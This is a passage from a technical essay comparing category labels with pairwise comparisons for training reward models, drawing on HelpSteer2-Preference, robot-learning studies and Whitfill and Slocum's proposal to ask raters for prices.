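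White and colleagues point out that a comparison with two possible replies carries at most one bit of information. The rater has to look at two items to make it. A label chosen from three categories can carry up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and the rater looks at only one item. The label reaches that maximum only if all three categories are equally common. If a rater calls 90% of answers "acceptable", 5% "bad" and 5% "good", a label carries 0.57 bits on average.

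This problem grows as training succeeds. Once a robot has learned to walk, most of its clips get the same label, "good", but comparing two of them still shows which is better. White and colleagues therefore suggest collecting ratings first, for fast early learning, and comparisons later, for refinement.

Category labels and pairwise comparisons capture much of the same information when people judge chatbot answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the graded comparison of two answers and the difference in their helpfulness scores. Comparisons added the most information when the scores were equal, because raters often still preferred one answer.

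### Human effort

White and colleagues measured how quickly people give each kind of label. Twenty people without special training taught simulated robots, once by rating clips as good or bad and once by comparing pairs of clips, in random order. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and each session lasted 30 minutes. On average, participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute, so a comparison took about 61% longer than a rating. On the running task, where the two clips often looked very similar, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating.

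In a questionnaire, participants described comparisons as more demanding and discouraging than ratings, and felt they had done the task better with ratings. However, they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

In these figures, ratings do better than comparisons per judgement but not per clip, because 8.7 comparisons involve watching 17.4 clips. This distinction matters for chatbots, where reading probably takes most of the time. If a rater needs a minute to read each answer and five seconds to decide, comparing two answers takes 125 seconds and labelling both takes 130. The developer therefore gets either one comparison or two labels for almost the same amount of the rater's time.

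The study also used only two categories, and rating on a finer scale may take longer. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* tested R4, a rating-based method that compares ranks, with human participants. They used more than two categories and still reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. However, they made no pairwise comparisons, so the workload figure can't show whether ratings or comparisons are easier.

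### A standard that shifts

Pairwise comparisons have a clear advantage over category labels when a rater grows stricter over time. A good answer labeled late in the day can end up in a lower category than a worse one labeled that morning. When the rater sees the two answers side by side, the same standard applies to both, so the rater still picks the better one.

Pairwise comparisons cancel out only changes in a rater's strictness. If a tired rater begins to prefer short answers, the weights change, and so do the comparisons.

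Developers can get some of the same protection from category labels by having a rater label both answers to a prompt in one sitting, as Wang and colleagues did with scores. They can also estimate separate thresholds for each session. Separate thresholds work only if every session contains a random mix of answers, because otherwise a stricter rater looks the same as a batch of worse answers.

R4 allows the categories to change during training. Early on, when the robot does almost everything badly, raters can use several grades of "bad", and later those grades merge into one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* relates this to research on how people recalibrate their standards. But any change to a category has to be explicit. If a rater adopts a stricter standard for "good" without saying so, the old and new "good" labels no longer mean the same thing.

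The order of the answers can also bias comparisons. Wang and colleagues' raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. When they scored the answers separately, the second answer scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, so separate scoring didn't remove the imbalance. Some of the imbalance may reflect better answers rather than bias, because stronger chatbots may have written more of the second answers.

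### Contradictory judgements

The two approaches handle the conflicting labels of answers A to D differently. The rater called A and D "good", B "acceptable" and C "bad", and disaggregation traced the conflict to A, B and D.

The four labels imply five pairwise comparisons, since they don't order A and D, which are in the same category. We can train a Bradley–Terry model on these five pairs, using a weighted sum of the two scores as the reward. The loss is lowest with a weight of about 0.47 for accuracy and 0.44 for courtesy.

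| Pair implied by the labels | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.33 |
| A beats C | 0.71 |
| B beats C | 0.84 |
| D beats B | 0.37 |
| D beats C | 0.75 |

The model ranks two of the five pairs in the wrong order. It gives B the highest reward (5.86, against 5.35 for D and 5.14 for A), although the rater called B only "acceptable". A policy trained on this reward would learn to write answers like B.

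Nothing in the output flags this conflict. The average loss is 0.58, a little better than the 0.69 of random guessing, and any set of noisy choices can produce a similar loss. An analyst with only four answers might notice that the loss won't fall further. Without D it would approach zero, because the remaining pairs are consistent and larger weights would fit them more and more closely. With 100,000 human comparisons, nobody expects a loss of zero, so the average loss doesn't reveal the conflict.

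This contrast comes more from the fitting method than from the form of the judgement. UTA applies the same linear programming to rankings and also reports conflicts. Ordinal regression on category labels, like Bradley–Terry, fits a compromise without reporting the conflicts.

A large neural network may be able to fit all five pairs by giving A and D high rewards, B a middling one and C a low one. Category labels on single items always put the items in some order, so without criteria the labels can't contradict each other unless the rater labels an item twice.

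Pairwise comparisons can contradict one another. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards reproduces all three choices, whatever criteria the rater used. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives the three answers equal rewards and each choice a probability of one half. An analyst can find such cycles without knowing anything about the answers, provided that the same answers appear in several pairs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* each prompt has only two answers, so no cycle can occur.

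Wang and colleagues filtered out contradictions between raters. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those differed by more than two grades. They also dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between raters, measured by a weighted kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, as expected when disagreements are removed.

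The filtering also seems to have helped the reward model. Its score on RewardBench fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the researchers kept pairs whose judgements varied widely, and to 92.3 when they also averaged all the judgements instead of only the closest three.

### Reward models trained on the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the two forms of data most directly, because its scores and comparisons cover the same prompts and answers. Wang and colleagues trained regression models on the helpfulness scores and Bradley–Terry models on 6,766 filtered comparisons, all starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

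| Reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, grade as margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, grade as weight | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with pairs derived from the scores | 92.9 |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry first, then regression | 92.2 |

The standard RLHF version, which keeps only the winner of each comparison, scores 1.5 points below regression. Weighting comparisons by their grade closes most of the gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the data matters little as long as the model uses all the information the rater provided.

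Training with regression first and then comparisons gave the best result, the order White and colleagues had suggested for robots. Comparisons derived from the scores gave no such gain, so the raters' direct comparisons did contain information that the scores lacked. Training in the reverse order didn't help, perhaps because a Bradley–Terry model's rewards range from about −35 to 5, which makes them a bad starting point for predicting scores from 0 to 4.

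The differences are small, and the researchers chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, which somewhat inflates all the figures. The raters also scored both answers before comparing them, so the scores may have influenced the comparisons. They never judged an answer on its own, as raters in a pure rating task would. No model learned thresholds, so the experiment tests category labels only indirectly.

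*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also found no special advantage for Bradley–Terry models. On two datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, reward models trained as classifiers generally did better over five runs, as measured by another reward model rather than human judgement.

There is less evidence on finished chatbots. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train one version of a chatbot on the raters' comparisons and another on pairs derived from the raters' scores. The first did better on AlpacaEval 2.0 (40.4 against 32.6) and Arena Hard (52.8 against 47.7), two tests in which a version of GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers with another model's. But the original chatbot scored 38.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 55.7 on Arena Hard, so neither version improved on Arena Hard. Because DPO needs pairs, the experiment also discarded the scores' information about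 absolute quality.

They also used reinforcement learning with two reward models. The language model trained with their best reward model, which learned from scores and then comparisons, scored 58.6 on Arena Hard, while the one trained with an older regression model scored 49.3. The older reward model was built on an earlier version of Llama, so the difference can't be attributed to the labels.

### Ratings and comparisons for robots

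Robot experiments test the trained system more directly, since a simulated task has a built-in score. White and colleagues first simulated the raters, giving both methods 1,000 judgements on a walking task and 2,000 on a task with a four-legged robot. Ratings did better than comparisons on the walking task with five or six categories, and on the four-legged robot task with two or three. Using the same number of categories for both tasks might therefore have shown an advantage on only one.

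In White and colleagues' study with people, seven participants taught the running robot and seven taught a swimming one, with equal time for both methods. Ratings did as well as comparisons or better. The study also reports a consistent advantage for ratings among the three best participants on each task, but selecting people by their results is a weak basis for comparing methods. One participant's ratings produced a runner that scored below −10, while most of the others ended above 20. With only seven people per task, one such failure changes the average considerably.

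*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* compares R4 with three methods that learn from comparisons:

- PEBBLE updates the rewards of the robot's past experience whenever the reward model changes.
- SURF also learns from clips that nobody has judged.
- QPA asks about clips that are close to the robot's current behaviour.

The test covered six simulated tasks with five runs each. On three tasks, R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods, including the older rating method RbRL, and on four it reached a significantly higher final score.

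Every method had the same number of judgements. This favoured the comparison methods, because a person would have had to watch twice as many clips to make the comparisons and, going by White and colleagues' timings, would have needed more time. But the test also favoured R4, because the simulated rater knew each clip's exact score and always put it in the right category. Real people would find it harder to apply absolute standards as consistently, especially with many categories.

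The other methods kept their usual schedule for requesting judgements because, according to the paper, R4's schedule made them worse. Without its own schedule and its own way of choosing clips, R4 did about as well on two of the three tasks. The human study compared R4 only with RbRL, so it's unclear whether R4 would beat methods that learn from real raters' pairwise comparisons.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader simulation with ten environments and six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two kinds of *descriptive* feedback, in which the rater judges a group of similar situations and actions instead of a single clip. The researchers used 10,000 clips or groups for each kind and repeated the process with five datasets.

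Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptive feedback usually did best, though demonstrations did best on the swimming task. But descriptions are hard to collect from people, who would first need the situations sorted into groups they can understand. The results give developers a reason to doubt that comparisons are always superior, but they don't establish that ratings are better.

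When Metz and colleagues then added noise, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward than those learned from descriptions. The simulated noise reversed a comparison mostly when the two clips were close in quality. The researchers acknowledge that this may understate human error, since people can also misclick on easy pairs. They also found that a more accurate reward model didn't reliably lead to a better-trained robot.

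### Can comparisons show which prompts matter most?

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only which of two answers to a prompt is better can always select the policy a developer would prefer.

1. The developer has preferences between whole policies, and these preferences are orderly enough for a single formula to represent them. With $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the value of a policy is

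$$V(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

2. Training can't produce the best answer to every prompt, so it has to accept worse answers to some prompts in return for better answers to others.
3. Each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt and records only the winner.
4. Two developers can agree on the better answer to every prompt and still disagree about which prompts matter more.
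5. These two developers would supply identical data. The algorithm would therefore give both the same policy, which is the wrong one for at least one of them.

Suppose policy P answers a medical question correctly and writes a plain advert, while policy Q answers it incorrectly and writes a polished advert. A hospital and an advertising agency both prefer the correct answer and the polished advert.

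| Developer | Gain from the correct medical answer | Gain from the polished advert | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 1 | P |
| Advertising agency | 1 | 10 | Q |

No number of further comparisons within the two prompts would distinguish the hospital from the agency.

The second step has some empirical support. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test comparisons during a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them, although the average loss fell. Training improved some answers at the expense of others, without any data on which mattered more.

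Defenders of RLHF can reply that the proof ignores noise in people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people choose one answer over another reveals how much better they consider it. Whitfill and Slocum answer that almost everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to one with it, and an answer without dangerous medical advice to one with it, so the frequencies are nearly the same even though the medical advice matters far more. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, so there is no frequency to observe. This second point is weaker because a network can pool data from many similar pairs.

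The proof doesn't cover graded comparisons, since they record more than which answer won. But a grade doesn't necessarily measure how important the difference is. Wang and colleagues told raters to choose "much better" whenever one answer was correct and the other wasn't, or when only one followed all the instructions. Using capital letters in a list when the user asked for lowercase could therefore count as heavily as giving the wrong dose of medicine.

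#### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. If $w_i$ is the price for replacing $y_i$ with $y_i'$, the reward model minimises

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

Prices can be compared across prompts, and one improvement worth $5 counts as much as five worth $1. Five raters gave more than 25,000 prices but paid no money. They informally estimated that naming a price took 6–10% longer than choosing the better response.

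The most direct test used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which policy they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on prices selected the preferred policy 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48. The problem described by the theorem is therefore real, but in this small setting comparisons alone usually selected the preferred policy.

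Results for a full chatbot are less convincing:

| Test | DPO on comparisons | DPO on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer favoured, all pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As expected from the argument, there are gains on important pairs and losses on style. But both chatbots favour the preferred answer only slightly more than half the time, and less often than that on pairs that differ in substance.

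Whitfill and Slocum also claim that the prices contradict the Bradley–Terry model because the prices' distribution isn't logistic. The model assumes a logistic distribution for the random error in judging a pair, not for the gaps between many different pairs, so this finding doesn't contradict it.

### Do category labels solve the problem?

Category labels can sometimes show which prompt matters more. Suppose the hospital's thresholds are 4 and 7 for every prompt. It labels the wrong medical answer "bad", the correct one "good", and both adverts "acceptable". The medical answers' scores must then differ by more than 3 and the adverts' scores by less than 3, so correcting the medical answer matters more than improving the advert. Comparisons within each prompt can't show this. However, the labels don't show which advert is better, so the developer would also need a comparison.

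Slightly different labels wouldn't settle which improvement is larger, because a jump of two categories can be smaller than a jump of one. If the polished advert were "good" and the plain one "acceptable", the gap between them could be tiny or, on a scale that ends at 10, as large as 6. The medical gap, which spans two categories, might be only a little over 3.

The inference also depends on the thresholds being equally far apart for every prompt. Multiplying the values of both adverts and the thresholds for adverts by ten changes no labels. The adverts' values can then differ by up to 30, which may outweigh the medical answer. If thresholds can vary in this way, Whitfill and Slocum's proof also applies to category labels, because two developers with different priorities can again supply identical data.

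A rater who is merely stricter about medical answers causes less trouble. If both of the rater's thresholds are 2 points higher for medical answers, the distance between "bad" and "good" is unchanged and the conclusion still holds. Similarly, Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt never changes which policy is best, since every policy has to answer that prompt.

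Raters probably don't keep the distance equal unless asked to. In HelpSteer2, a helpfulness score of 4 means "perfectly helpful" and 0 means "not helpful", whatever the prompt. A wrong answer about a film's release date and a wrong answer about a dose can both get 0. The score measures how helpful an answer is for its prompt, and a reward model trained on it treats all prompts as equally important. Developers who want labels to reflect the stakes could define the categories by consequences, such as by reserving "bad" for answers that could harm someone. They could also set the importance of each type of prompt themselves.

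Another option is to compare answers to different prompts. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. But the experiments judged quality with a reward model that scores all answers on a single scale. People may not have such a scale in mind when they compare, for example, a good poem with a mediocre recipe.

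### When each approach fits

Category labels and disaggregation suit a bank that wants to use forty past applications to learn how a credit officer weighs income against debt. The criteria are known, the officer can review every conflict, and the bank needs to know which applications are acceptable, not only which is best. Pairwise comparisons would take more judgements and wouldn't show the threshold for an acceptable application.

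Pairwise comparisons are a reasonable choice for a chatbot developer who has 100,000 free-text answers, no table of criteria, and no way to discuss each conflict with the rater. They are particularly suitable for good answers that would all get the same label, and they also protect against raters who grow stricter. The evidence from *HelpSteer2-Preference* favours recording how strongly the rater prefers the winner, and also scoring each answer separately if the budget allows.

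The choice also depends on how the reward will be used. Reinforcement learning can work with differences between answers to the same prompt, which comparisons provide, but removing bad answers from a training set requires an absolute standard. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for this, because a score of 3 out of 4 has a fixed meaning. By contrast, the rewards from their best Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

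Published practice in 2025 and 2026 mixes the two forms. Lambert reports that developers most commonly reduce human comparisons to a winner and a loser. Developers have also made wider use of rubrics, whose grades resemble category labels but come from a language model. Open reward models had combined the two forms earlier. Wang and colleagues trained a model on scores and then on comparisons, and it led the RewardBench ranking in October 2024. This evidence does not show how the largest AI companies divide their raters' time between labelling and comparing.
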